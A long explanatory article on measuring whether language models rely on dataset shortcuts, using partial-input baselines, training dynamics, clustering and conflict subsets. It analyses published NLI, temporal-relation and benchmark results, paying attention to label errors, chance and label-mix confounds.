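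In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited premises to test whether a model trained on both sentences depends on cues in the hypothesis. They started with SNLI test examples that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

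For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is in a green field, so the label is *contradiction*. Editing the premise so that she rides the ox through the Sahara changes the label to *entailment*. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

One of the two researchers edited 50 examples for each change of label, and the other checked them without seeing the intended label. The table shows RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the edited examples.

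| Accuracy, percent | new label *entailment* | new label *neutral* | new label *contradiction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| was *entailment* | | 76 | 76 |
| was *neutral* | 42 | | 78 |
| was *contradiction* | 90 | 78 | |

The average is 73 percent, so the model used the premise. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored only 16 percent on the same examples. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, which is to decide whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75 percent on those edited examples.

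Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but it was 42 percent when *neutral* changed to *entailment*. With 50 examples the margin of error is about 14 points, so chance can't explain a result this low. Cues for *neutral* in the hypothesis, such as an added purpose, may have kept the model from changing its answer. Confirming every detail of a long hypothesis may also be harder than finding one detail that contradicts it. RoBERTa scored 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test set, so even its average on the edited examples is much lower. They conclude that a successful partial-input model is a warning sign but doesn't prove that models trained on the same data ignore the rest of the input.

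Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger test without hand-written edits. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be *neutral*, so they counted how often a model's prediction changed when it had first been *entailment* or *contradiction*.

The result depended on the dataset. Models trained on RTE changed their answer at least 97 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 47 to 82 percent, so the models often kept their answer even when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat a majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed their answers more than 95 percent of the time. Strong cues in a dataset therefore don't reliably show that full models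 depend on them. When partial-input models beat the baseline by less than 10 points, though, full models nearly always used both parts of the input.

These results don't contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, because the datasets differ. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because two random captions often describe "a man" or "a boy" and seem to be about the same person. Only 70 percent of the swapped SNLI pairs they checked were neutral. They also warn that a model can pass their test by using a different shortcut. A model that answers *entailment* whenever the two sentences share many words would change its answer, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

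### Examples that stay improbable during training

The second procedure doesn't hide any of the input. It uses the fact that models tend to learn a shortcut before its exceptions. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced two measures of how a model's answer to an example changes over training. The first, confidence, is the average probability the model gives the correct label:

μ_i = (1/E) · Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i),

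where E is the number of passes through the training data and p_e is the probability after pass e. The second, variability, measures how much this probability changes between passes. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence, ambiguous ones have high variability, and hard-to-learn ones keep a low probability throughout. To flag conflicts, an evaluator takes the examples with the lowest confidence.

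| Training example (invented) | pass 1 | pass 2 | pass 3 | pass 4 | pass 5 | confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "see, sick" with the usual order | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| the doctor sentence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| an ordinary sentence with the wrong label | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The last row shows the main objection to this method: hard-to-learn examples are often errors in the data. Even a model that understands the text perfectly will give a wrong label a low probability. If the model gradually learns a true conflict example, it may have higher confidence in that example's label than in the wrong one, so a strict cutoff would select the error first.

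The model can't memorise test examples as it can training examples, because it never trains on them. An example's confidence is the average of the model's predictions for it after each training pass, so a low value means that the model kept getting it wrong. The flagged test examples are therefore mostly ones the flagging model got wrong, whether because of a shortcut, a difficult text or a wrong label.

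### Minorities within clusters

The third procedure is the most similar to a bias score. It replaces the named pattern with a cluster, a group of examples that a model represents similarly. The score is the share of the cluster's examples that have a given label, and the procedure flags examples whose label isn't the most common one in their cluster.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, developed a version that needs no knowledge of the task. They first trained RoBERTa-base on the dataset and took the vector, or list of numbers, it uses to represent each whole example. Clustering these vectors directly didn't work well, because training on the task had already separated the examples by label. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, less than 5 percent of the examples in an average cluster had a minority label.

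They therefore divided the examples into 1,500 small groups and trained a fresh model for one pass to predict each example's group instead of its task label. They then sorted the new model's vectors into ten clusters. On SST-2, this raised the average share of minority examples to 15 percent. They assigned each test example to the cluster of its nearest training example and flagged it as a conflict example if its label differed from the cluster's majority label.

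With only ten clusters for MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, each cluster is a broad pattern that nobody has described. The rule also ignores the base rate, unlike Fang and colleagues' rule. In a cluster that is 45 percent *entailment*, 40 percent *neutral* and 15 percent *contradiction*, it flags the neutral examples even though 40 percent is above their base rate of a third. For two of their datasets, Reif and Schwartz flagged only examples with the least common label in each cluster, because the usual rule would have flagged more than 40 percent of the training set.

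### Biased training sets and conflict test sets

Reif and Schwartz used all three procedures to make a harder test. They removed the flagged examples from the training set, which left it biased, and kept only the flagged examples in the test set. A model then had to overcome the shortcuts without having seen any of the exceptions the procedure flagged.

They applied this to MultiNLI and three other datasets. QQP contains pairs of Quora questions, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. ANLI contains NLI examples that people wrote to fool existing models. For WANLI, a language model wrote examples resembling difficult ones from MultiNLI, and people revised and labelled them. The biased training sets contained 79 to 87 percent of the original examples.

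For the training data, Reif and Schwartz changed the partial-input procedure to flag the examples where the partial-input model's average confidence was lowest, because a model gets nearly all of its own training examples right by the end of training. They used RoBERTa-base for all the flagging and tested the larger models RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on each conflict subset, first after training on the full data, then after training on the biased data.

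| Accuracy on the conflict subset, percent | partial input | clusters | training dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 79.7 → 68.2 | 71.9 → 50.5 | 59.9 → 51.7 |
| QQP | 78.6 → 60.3 | 73.5 → 31.3 | 59.4 → 49.0 |
| WANLI | 59.5 → 43.5 | 60.2 → 25.8 | 19.7 → 13.7 |
| ANLI | 34.9 → 16.0 | 44.3 → 12.3 | 14.8 → 5.8 |
| mean drop, both models | 15.8 | 31.8 | 10.1 |

The drops measure the difference between two training methods on the same test examples, so they aren't conflict gaps. Having less data doesn't explain the drops, since training on a random subset of the same size made little difference. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MultiNLI's ordinary validation set fell only from 90.4 to 88.4 percent, so an ordinary test would have shown almost none of the damage.

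The subset chosen with training dynamics had the lowest scores but the smallest drop. Even with the full training data, RoBERTa-large got only 14.8 percent of these ANLI examples right, less than half of what guessing would give. Such a low score is likely if the subset consists largely of examples that RoBERTa-base got wrong, because a larger version of the same model will probably repeat many of its mistakes. Wrong labels would also keep the scores low, whatever the training data.

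The large drop for clusters is partly due to how the settings were chosen. Reif and Schwartz tried different settings on SST-2, kept the one that produced the largest drop, and used it for the other datasets. They didn't tune the other two procedures this way. The clusters also vary between runs, and across three random starting points on SST-2, the drop averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.9. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clusters find shortcuts better than partial-input models do.

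Removing every minority example also makes the shortcut predict the label perfectly in most of the training data. If a cluster's majority label covers 80 percent of its examples, removing the others raises that share to 100 percent, while in the conflict subset the share is zero. RoBERTa-large's 31.3 percent accuracy on QQP is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so on most of these examples it gave the label it had learned from the biased training data. How much this counts against the model is debatable, since the training data contained few examples where the shortcut failed.

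Because real training sets usually contain some exceptions, Reif and Schwartz put conflict examples back in stages. Restoring 20 percent closed about half the accuracy gap between training on the biased set and training on the full set. For MultiNLI, this is roughly 16,600 of the 82,800 removed examples and would bring accuracy to about 61 percent. Further gains needed many more examples, and even restoring 70 percent didn't fully close the gap. Methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts barely helped when models were trained only on the biased set.

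### Comparison with hand-made test sets

Reif and Schwartz also compared their cluster-based conflict subsets with HANS and PAWS, two test sets built to expose shortcuts based on shared words.

| RoBERTa-large, accuracy in percent | full training data | biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI conflict subset | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| HANS, all | 78.2 | 51.4 |
| HANS, non-entailment only | 56.5 | 2.9 |
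| QQP conflict subset | 73.5 | 31.3 |
| PAWS, all | 51.5 | 44.5 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates only | 17.7 | 4.9 |

Models trained on the biased MultiNLI data got almost none of HANS's non-entailment examples right. The clusters must therefore have captured much of the word-overlap shortcut, although nobody had specified that shortcut in advance. The result also fits Tu and colleagues' finding that models need the few counterexamples in MultiNLI to do well on HANS.

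The overall scores are harder to compare because HANS has two labels and the conflict subset has three. Guessing would give 50 percent on HANS and about 33 percent on the conflict subset. After biased training, the models scored 51.4 percent on HANS and 50.5 percent on the conflict subset. Reif and Schwartz conclude that their subset is slightly harder, but HANS is harder relative to guessing.

The automatic subsets cover more kinds of error than HANS and PAWS, where nearly all the difficulty is in one label. RoBERTa-large scored 99.8 percent on HANS's entailment examples, because they agree with the shortcut. On the MultiNLI conflict subset, even with full training, it scored 51 percent on entailment, 76 percent on neutral and 78 percent on contradiction. The disadvantage of the automatic subsets is that a failure on a cluster's minority examples doesn't point to a known shortcut, as a failure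 on HANS does.

### Different flagging models find different conflicts

The choice of flagging model can determine which examples count as conflicts. Amirkhani, AzariJafari and colleagues (2020) built *FarsTail*, a Persian NLI dataset, from multiple-choice questions in Iranian university exams. They flagged its 1,564 test examples with two models, a multilingual BERT given only the hypothesis and a model given only a word-similarity score for the two sentences. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.3 and 56.5 percent.

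| Test examples | word-overlap model right | word-overlap model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis-only model right | 497 (32%) | 368 (23%) |
| hypothesis-only model wrong | 386 (25%) | 313 (20%) |

The two models agreed on whether an example was easy or hard in 52 percent of cases. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed in 51 percent if their errors had been unrelated. Conflicts for one model were therefore hardly more likely than other examples to be conflicts for the second.

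The conflict gaps also differed between the splits. Multilingual BERT trained on complete examples had a gap of 9.5 points on the hypothesis-only split and 14.8 on the overlap split. Two of the three older models also had a larger gap on the overlap split, and the third had about the same gap on both. Amirkhani and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on overlap than on cues in the hypothesis. The mix of labels could also explain the larger gap. The overlap model did worst on contradictions, so its hard subset contains many of them, and contradictions were also the most difficult label for the models under test. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by comparing easy and hard examples within each label.

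### Data written by language models

The flagging model's training data also affects the result, as experiments with model-written NLI data show. Hypothesis-only classifiers do very well on hypotheses written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, also tested classifiers on datasets the classifiers had not been trained on. The table shows the share of examples that each of their BERT classifiers got wrong and would therefore flag.

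| Percent flagged | in SNLI | in Llama-2's data | in Mistral's data | in GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier trained on SNLI | 28 | 30 | 35 | 12 |
| classifier trained on GPT-4's data | 35 | 27 | 32 | 4 |

The SNLI classifier did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new ones from SNLI, so GPT-4 must use many of the same cues as the crowd workers, and use them more consistently. One reason may be that GPT-4 and the crowd workers received the same instructions, which include "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis. The word "outdoors" became a strong sign of *entailment* in both datasets.

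A classifier trained on GPT-4's own data would flag only 4 percent of the 6,525 evaluation examples, or about 260. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's examples by hand, they disagreed with nearly 6 percent of the labels. Wrong labels could make up a noticeable part of this small conflict subset, so someone would have to read the flagged examples before using them. Wrong labels can also end up among the easy examples. If GPT-4 writes a hypothesis in its usual style for *entailment* but the premise doesn't support it, the classifier will probably still predict the recorded label.

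### Logs of AI agents

Xu and Gao apply partial-input flagging to newer benchmarks in which a language model judge finds the step where an agent went wrong. They define "residual accuracy" as the judge's accuracy on the examples that a cue-only predictor gets wrong. On the AFTraj benchmark, a word-based classifier that saw only the current turn found the error in 82 of the 163 failed runs. GPT-4.1, which saw everything up to that turn, also found it in 82, but only 36 runs were in both sets.

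| | classifier right | classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 right | 36 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 wrong | 46 | 35 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy was 57 percent on the runs the classifier got wrong and 44 percent on the others, so the conflict gap is negative. The two had the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 evidently found many errors in a different way. The classifier did much better on errors researchers had inserted (66 percent) than on the agents' own mistakes (20 percent), while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the agents' own mistakes. This difference explains only a small part of the negative gap. The 57 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points because there were so few runs.

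The method stops working when a cue is almost perfect. In ALFAgent's logs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always ends at the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of 311 runs. This leaves a conflict subset of one run, and the word-based classifier leaves none. GPT-4.1 found only 58.8 percent of these errors, so it can't have relied fully on either cue. But two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 percent, and the conflict subset was too small to show whether they had learned to find errors or only to locate the end of the reasoning. To find out, Xu and Gao had to add reasoning after the error in the logs so that the cue pointed to the wrong step.

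## Reading the gap between conflict examples and the rest

An evaluator can score a model separately on the conflict subset and on the remaining examples. Fang and colleagues did this on both their datasets, and on MATRES their trained model was less accurate on the conflict examples for all four patterns. They took this as a sign that the model had learned the patterns. The same gap could arise if the two groups contain different labels, if the subset is too small, if many apparent conflicts are mislabeled, or if the pattern is good evidence when a text is unclear.

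Fang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, from 2019, and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, so their scores are no guide to current systems. The scores are still worth examining closely because they published enough figures to check some of these explanations.

### The scores on MATRES and TORQUE

Fang and colleagues report two versions of a measure called F1. For a single label, precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the examples with that label that the model gets right. F1 combines the two:

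F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, so a label on 2 percent of the examples counts as much as one on 50 percent. Micro-F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the right and wrong answers for all labels together. On MATRES, where each example has one label and the model gives one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy. A model that always answers *before* has a micro-F1 of 52.3 percent but a macro-F1 of about 17 percent.

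| Pattern in MATRES | RoBERTa micro-F1, conflicts | rest | RoBERTa macro-F1, conflicts | rest | GPT-3.5 micro-F1, conflicts | rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb pair | 59.7 | 75.7 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| order of mention | 59.2 | 76.8 | 27.1 | 21.7 | 2.57 | 85.8 |
| tense pair | 54.8 | 72.8 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 36.7 | 60.3 |
| grammatical link | 58.5 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 45.7 | 28.6 | 57.7 |

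RoBERTa's micro-F1 is 11.5 to 18 points lower on conflict examples than on the rest. A model that always predicted a pattern's majority relation would get almost none of the conflict examples right. RoBERTa got more than half of them right, so it can't have relied on any one of these patterns alone.

It isn't clear which examples make up "the rest". RoBERTa's micro-F1 on the whole of MATRES was 70.8, higher than its score on either group for the grammatical link, which is impossible if the two groups together make up the whole set. Perhaps the rest contains only pairs with a direct grammatical link, which would be a sensible comparison but different from comparing the conflict examples with all the others.

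On TORQUE, F1 measures how closely the events a model picks match the correct ones. Exact match is the share of questions where the model picks exactly the right set.

| Pattern in TORQUE | RoBERTa F1, conflicts | rest | GPT-3.5 F1, conflicts | rest | GPT-3.5 exact match, conflicts | rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb pair | 73.3 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 51.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| single verb | 75.1 | 76.2 | 47.0 | 30.4 | 4.6 | 25.0 |
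| order of mention | 69.0 | 75.2 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| tense pair | 72.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| single tense | 72.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 30.0 | 5.7 | 25.3 |
| grammatical link | 78.6 | 81.2 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

RoBERTa's gaps in F1 were much smaller here, between 1 and 6 points. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 on the conflict examples for every pattern. Fang and colleagues suggest that it was affected less because they had not trained it on the skewed data. But its exact-match score was lower on the conflict examples for five of the six patterns, and by about 20 points for the two single-event patterns.

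The two measures may disagree because about 22 percent of the questions have no correct event. These questions have no pair of events to count, so they can't be conflicts and all fall in the rest. Any event a model picks for them is wrong, which lowers F1 on the rest. GPT-3.5 often answered "none", which is an exact match only on these questions. An evaluator could test this explanation by leaving these questions out.

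### Different labels in the two groups

The largest gap in either table is GPT-3.5's on the order of mention in MATRES, 2.57 percent against 85.8. Fang and colleagues think this gap arose because GPT-3.5 processes text from left to right, which led it to rely on the position of the events. But they also report that GPT-3.5 answered *before* on 97 percent of all examples, which they call a label bias.

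A label bias alone would be enough to produce the gap on the order-of-mention subset. The subset seems to consist of all 477 examples that aren't labelled *before*, so a model that always answered *before* would score zero on it and 100 percent on the rest.

Fang and colleagues don't give the labels in each group, but one can test this idea against their scores. Suppose the rest contains only *before*. RoBERTa's 76.8 percent accuracy is then its recall for *before*, and its precision is 100 percent, because no other label is there to be mistaken for *before*. That gives

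F1 for *before* = 2 · 1 · 0.768 / (1 + 0.768) = 0.869.

The other three labels have an F1 of zero, so the average over four labels is 0.217, which matches the published macro-F1 of 21.7. This also explains why RoBERTa's macro-F1 is higher on the conflicts, although its accuracy is lower there. The match doesn't prove that all the examples in the group share one label, because a mixed group would give the same figure if every correct prediction was *before* and every error confused *before* with another label.

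GPT-3.5's scores fit less well. It got 53.3 percent of the whole sample right but only 2.57 percent of the conflict examples, or about 12 of them. That leaves about 521 right answers among the other 523 examples, or 99.6 percent, which is close to what one would expect if they all have the label *before*. But the published accuracy on those examples is 85.8 percent, with a macro-F1 of 26.3, and those two scores can't both be right if every example in that group is labeled *before*. Either the group included other labels when Fang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5, or one of the figures is wrong.

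The makeup of the conflict group is much less doubtful. A model that nearly always answers *before* scored only 2.57 percent on it, so the group must contain almost no *before* examples. Both order-of-mention gaps therefore compare a group with almost no *before* examples to one that is mostly or entirely *before*, which makes them poor evidence that either model used the order of mention.

GPT-3.5 nearly always answered *before*, so its accuracy on a group is a rough estimate of the share of examples labeled *before*. That share is about the same for verb-pair conflicts and the rest (55 and 57 percent), but lower for conflicts in tense (37 and 60) and grammatical link (29 and 58). If the order-of-mention split really is a split by label, RoBERTa got 76.8 percent of the *before* examples right and 59.2 percent of the others. The lower share of *before* would then account for about 5 points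 of the 11.5-point gap for grammatical link, 4 of the 18 points for tense, and almost none of the gap for verb pairs.

This estimate treats all the other labels alike, but *equal* is much harder than *after*. *Extracting Temporal Event Relation with Syntax-guided Graph Transformer* (2021) reports that a system trained on MATRES got none of the simultaneous pairs right, and attributes this to their low share of 3.7 percent. Almost any *equal* pair is a conflict under Fang and colleagues' thresholds, so such pairs could make up much of a small conflict subset. At 3.7 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain 37 of them. If all 37 were conflicts, they would make up a quarter of the 148 verb-pair conflicts, and a model that failed on all of them could show the whole 16-point gap without using verb pairs. The real number of *equal* conflicts is probably lower, because verb pairs absent from the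 training data can't be conflicts.

The remedy is to compare conflicts and other examples that have the same label, and then to average the differences:

matched gap = Σ_y w_y · [acc_rest(y) − acc_conflict(y)],

where acc is the accuracy on examples with label y and w_y is that label's share of the conflict subset. A model that merely prefers one label has a matched gap of zero.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, by label and by the group a comment mentions.

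| Accuracy, percent | toxic comments | non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| mention Christians | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| mention Muslims | 62.1 | 89.4 |
| mention LGBTQ people | 72.1 | 82.2 |
| mention Black people | 74.6 | 74.6 |

For comments about Christians, toxic is the unusual label, and the gap between the columns is 39 points. Most of that gap could be due to the label itself, since the classifier was less accurate on toxic comments for most of the groups. Comparing groups within a column is more informative because the label is the same. Among non-toxic comments, accuracy was 22 points lower for those that mentioned Black people than for those that mentioned Christians. Among toxic comments, it was 17 points higher. A general difficulty with toxic comments would not produce these differences, but a classifier that is more likely to label a comment toxic when it mentions Black people would.

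The same confusion affects widely used image benchmarks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) points out that only 15 percent of the portraits in the CelebA dataset show blond people, with 24 percent among women and 2 percent among men. A low score on blond men could therefore come from the link between hair colour and gender or from the rarity of the blond label.

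Evaluators can match on other differences in the same way. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict what happens in simulated text environments. The 20 models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 53.2 percent of error items, where the correct outcome is an error or a blocked action, and on 16.2 percent of normal items, where the action works. The models predicted an error on only 1.2 percent of normal items, which suggests that a preference for predicting errors does not explain the gap. The items also differed in how far back the models had to look. A typical error item depended on something 31 turns back, and a typical normal item on something 309 turns back. Nearly all the error items belong to one type, called L0. When the comparison included only L0 items, the models succeeded on 53.2 percent of error items and 39.8 percent of normal items. The gap fell from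 37 points to 13, and 6 of the 20 models did better on the normal items.

Matching can't fix the order-of-mention comparison in MATRES because one group has almost no *before* examples to match. An evaluator would need pairs listed in the opposite order from the text, because on those pairs a model that always answers *before* and a model that follows the order of mention give different answers.

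### Chance

Splitting a subset by label makes it smaller, and some of these subsets are small already. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two accuracies is about

1.96 · √( p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c + p_r(1 − p_r)/n_r ),

where p_c and n_c are the accuracy on the conflicts and their number, and p_r and n_r are the same for the rest. The table applies this to RoBERTa's scores, assuming that the rest means all the other examples in the sample of 1,000.

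| Pattern in MATRES | conflicts | gap, points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb pair | 148 | 16.0 | 8 to 24 |
| order of mention | 477 | 17.6 | 12 to 23 |
| tense pair | 210 | 18.0 | 11 to 25 |
| grammatical link | 42 | 11.5 | −4 to 27 |

The grammatical link has only 42 conflict examples, so its margin of error is about 15 points, which is larger than the gap. Chance alone could explain that gap, but the others are too large for that.

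These intervals could be too wide or too narrow. Fang and colleagues drew the sample to test large language models cheaply, and they may have scored RoBERTa on all of the roughly 6,000 development pairs. With six times as many conflict examples, the margin for the grammatical link would be about 6 points and the gap would be clear. But the formula treats the examples as independent, and several pairs can come from the same article. A model may get all the pairs from one article wrong for the same reason, which would make the true margin wider.

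When Fang and colleagues raised the thresholds to the base rates, RoBERTa's gap fell from 16.0 to 12.7 points for verb pairs and from 18.0 to 11.9 for tense pairs. Calculated from these figures, its accuracy on the weaker conflicts that the new thresholds added is about 68 percent for the 81 verb pairs and 65 percent for the 208 tense pairs. Both fall between its accuracy on the stronger conflicts and its accuracy on the rest. This order is expected if the model uses a pattern, since it should then fail more often where the skew is stronger. But the two estimates are uncertain by about 10 and 6 points, and label errors and unclear texts would produce the same order.

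Results also vary by chance between training runs of the same model on the same data. Reif and Schwartz trained RoBERTa-large three times on MultiNLI and tested it on the conflict subset they had found by clustering. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.3 points on the whole subset but 3.5 points on its entailment examples. They warn that their approach is poorly suited to small test sets, because their conflict subsets contained only 13 to 21 percent of the original test examples.

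An evaluator should report the number of conflict examples and an interval for the gap, preferably over several training runs. If the interval includes zero, the model may still rely on the shortcut. For the grammatical link in MATRES, the result is compatible with both no gap and a gap of 27 points.

### Wrong labels collect among the conflicts

Selecting examples by bias score concentrates wrong labels in the conflict subset, and more data doesn't fix this. For example, if the true label for 1,000 examples of the "see, sick" pattern is *after* in 900 cases and *before* in 100, and annotators record the opposite label for 5 percent of each group, the conflict subset will contain 140 examples labeled *before*, 45 of them wrongly.

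| Recorded label | correct | wrong | share wrong, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *before* (apparent conflicts) | 95 | 45 | 32 |
| *after* (the rest) | 855 | 5 | 0.6 |

Most labeling errors occur on examples whose correct label is the common one, because most examples have that label. Each of these errors puts the example among the apparent conflicts. A model that read every text perfectly would score 68 percent on the apparent conflicts and 99.4 percent on the rest, and the gap of almost 32 points would be entirely due to annotation errors.

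The 5 percent error rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average label error rate of 3.3 percent across ten commonly used datasets and a rate of 23.7 percent in one dataset of relations, which it attributes to the annotation guidelines. With the same 90/10 split, different error rates would have the following effects.

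| Error rate, percent | wrong labels among apparent conflicts, percent | conflict gap of a perfect reader, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 23.7 | 74 | 70 |

The calculation assumes that annotation errors are random. If annotators rely on the pattern themselves, they will sometimes record *after* when the text clearly puts the visit first. Those errors end up in the rest of the examples, where a model that uses the shortcut is marked correct for repeating them. Poor guidelines can also cause errors in either direction.

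Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that covers every way of selecting examples:

θ = π · c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, c is the share of the wrongly labelled examples that the selection keeps, f is the share of all examples that it keeps, and θ is the resulting share of wrong labels. In the "see, sick" case, π is 5 percent, c is 90 percent (45 of 50) and f is 14 percent, which gives the same 32 percent.

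Guo measured this effect in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 of his classifiers got wrong. Only 11 percent of these images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a search for hard examples is meant to find. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

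That result applies most directly to conflict subsets chosen by a model's mistakes. Selecting by counts doesn't use any model's answers, so it picks up wrong labels only through the mechanism in the "see, sick" example. The evidence from language data also concerns selection by a model. In *Dataset Cartography*, a simple classifier used RoBERTa's confidence during training to flag about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples as likely label errors. Two of the researchers then labelled 50 flagged examples and 50 others without seeing the original labels. They found that 76 percent of the flagged examples they checked were wrongly labelled or ambiguous, compared with 4 percent of the others.

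### Errors or honest disagreement?

Wrong labels and ambiguity are different problems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied AFLite, a filter that trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations and removes the examples that most of them get right. They applied it to the validation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, where each example has labels from five annotators. When the filter used a stronger model, the annotators had agreed less about the remaining examples. When it used the strongest model, none of the models tested scored above 45 percent on the remaining MultiNLI examples, although most scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full set. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

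Other studies differ on whether hard examples tend to be mislabelled. *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* (2024), which introduces a Romanian NLI dataset, reports that annotators agreed less on hard-to-learn examples and interprets this as a sign that more of those labels may be wrong. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging story similarity, re-examined the examples that most systems missed and found highly ambiguous cases but no clear annotation errors. Annotator agreement was low throughout that task, at about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

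People often disagree about the order of events. According to *TIMELINE* (2023), annotators agreed only about 55 percent of the time in TimeBank, one of the collections that MATRES draws on. MATRES raised this to 84 percent with a stricter scheme. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018) explains that part of the change was to compare only when events start, because their end points had caused much of the confusion. At 84 percent agreement, more than a few labels may still be doubtful, though this doesn't mean that 16 percent are wrong.

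Faulty labels matter more as models improve. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined answers from leading models that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and traced 63 percent of these cases to faults in the benchmarks. When a model makes few real mistakes, most of its recorded failures will come from faulty examples, which are concentrated in the conflict subset.

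The remedy is to have people label the examples again, but the choice of examples matters. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts relabelled examples on which language models disagreed with the original label, and they found many errors in every dataset. Checking only disagreements finds errors efficiently, but it biases the corrected score. Nobody checks the examples where the model agrees with a wrong label, so the corrections can raise the model's score but not lower it. There can also be many errors among the unflagged examples. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts found that about 16 percent of the ImageNet labels an automatic check had passed were also wrong, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6 to nearly 20 percent. An evaluator should therefore draw random examples from both the conflicts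 and the rest, and hide the recorded label and the model's answer from the annotators.

One person could check the labels on all 148 conflict examples in Fang and colleagues' verb pairs in a day or two. If RoBERTa is as accurate on correctly labelled conflicts as on the other examples, at 75.7 percent, about 31 of the 148 would have to be mislabelled to bring its score on the conflicts down to 59.7 percent.

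Guo's results suggest that such checks work, though they don't always change the outcome. ImageNet-A contains images that a classifier got wrong and that people then judged to be clear. Based on one annotator's blind labels, 10 percent of its labels are wrong, a share no higher than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32 percent of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring models against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point.

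When annotators genuinely disagree about an example, relabelling it won't produce one correct answer. Phang and colleagues recommend collecting more labels for such examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers split, because plain accuracy counts only the majority label as correct, even when the vote was three to two.

### What an ideal reader would get wrong

Even with perfect labels, the best possible reader can score lower on conflict examples than on the rest. If "see, sick" goes with *after* nine times in ten and a text gives no clue to the order, *after* is the best answer. It will be right for 90 percent of such texts, and all of the errors will be conflict examples.

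Suppose 800 of 1,000 "see, sick" texts make the order clear and 200 give no clue, with the same 90/10 split in both groups. Three kinds of reader would score as follows.

| Accuracy, percent | rest (900) | conflicts (100) | gap, points | all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the pattern | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| uses the text, and the pattern if the text gives no clue | 100 | 80 | 20 | 98 |
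| uses only the text, and guesses if it gives no clue | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The second reader makes the fewest errors and has a gap of 20 points, while the third has no gap but makes five times as many errors. Reducing the gap to zero can therefore make a model worse at the task, at least on data with the same proportions. On data where people usually see the doctor first, the second reader would lose its advantage.

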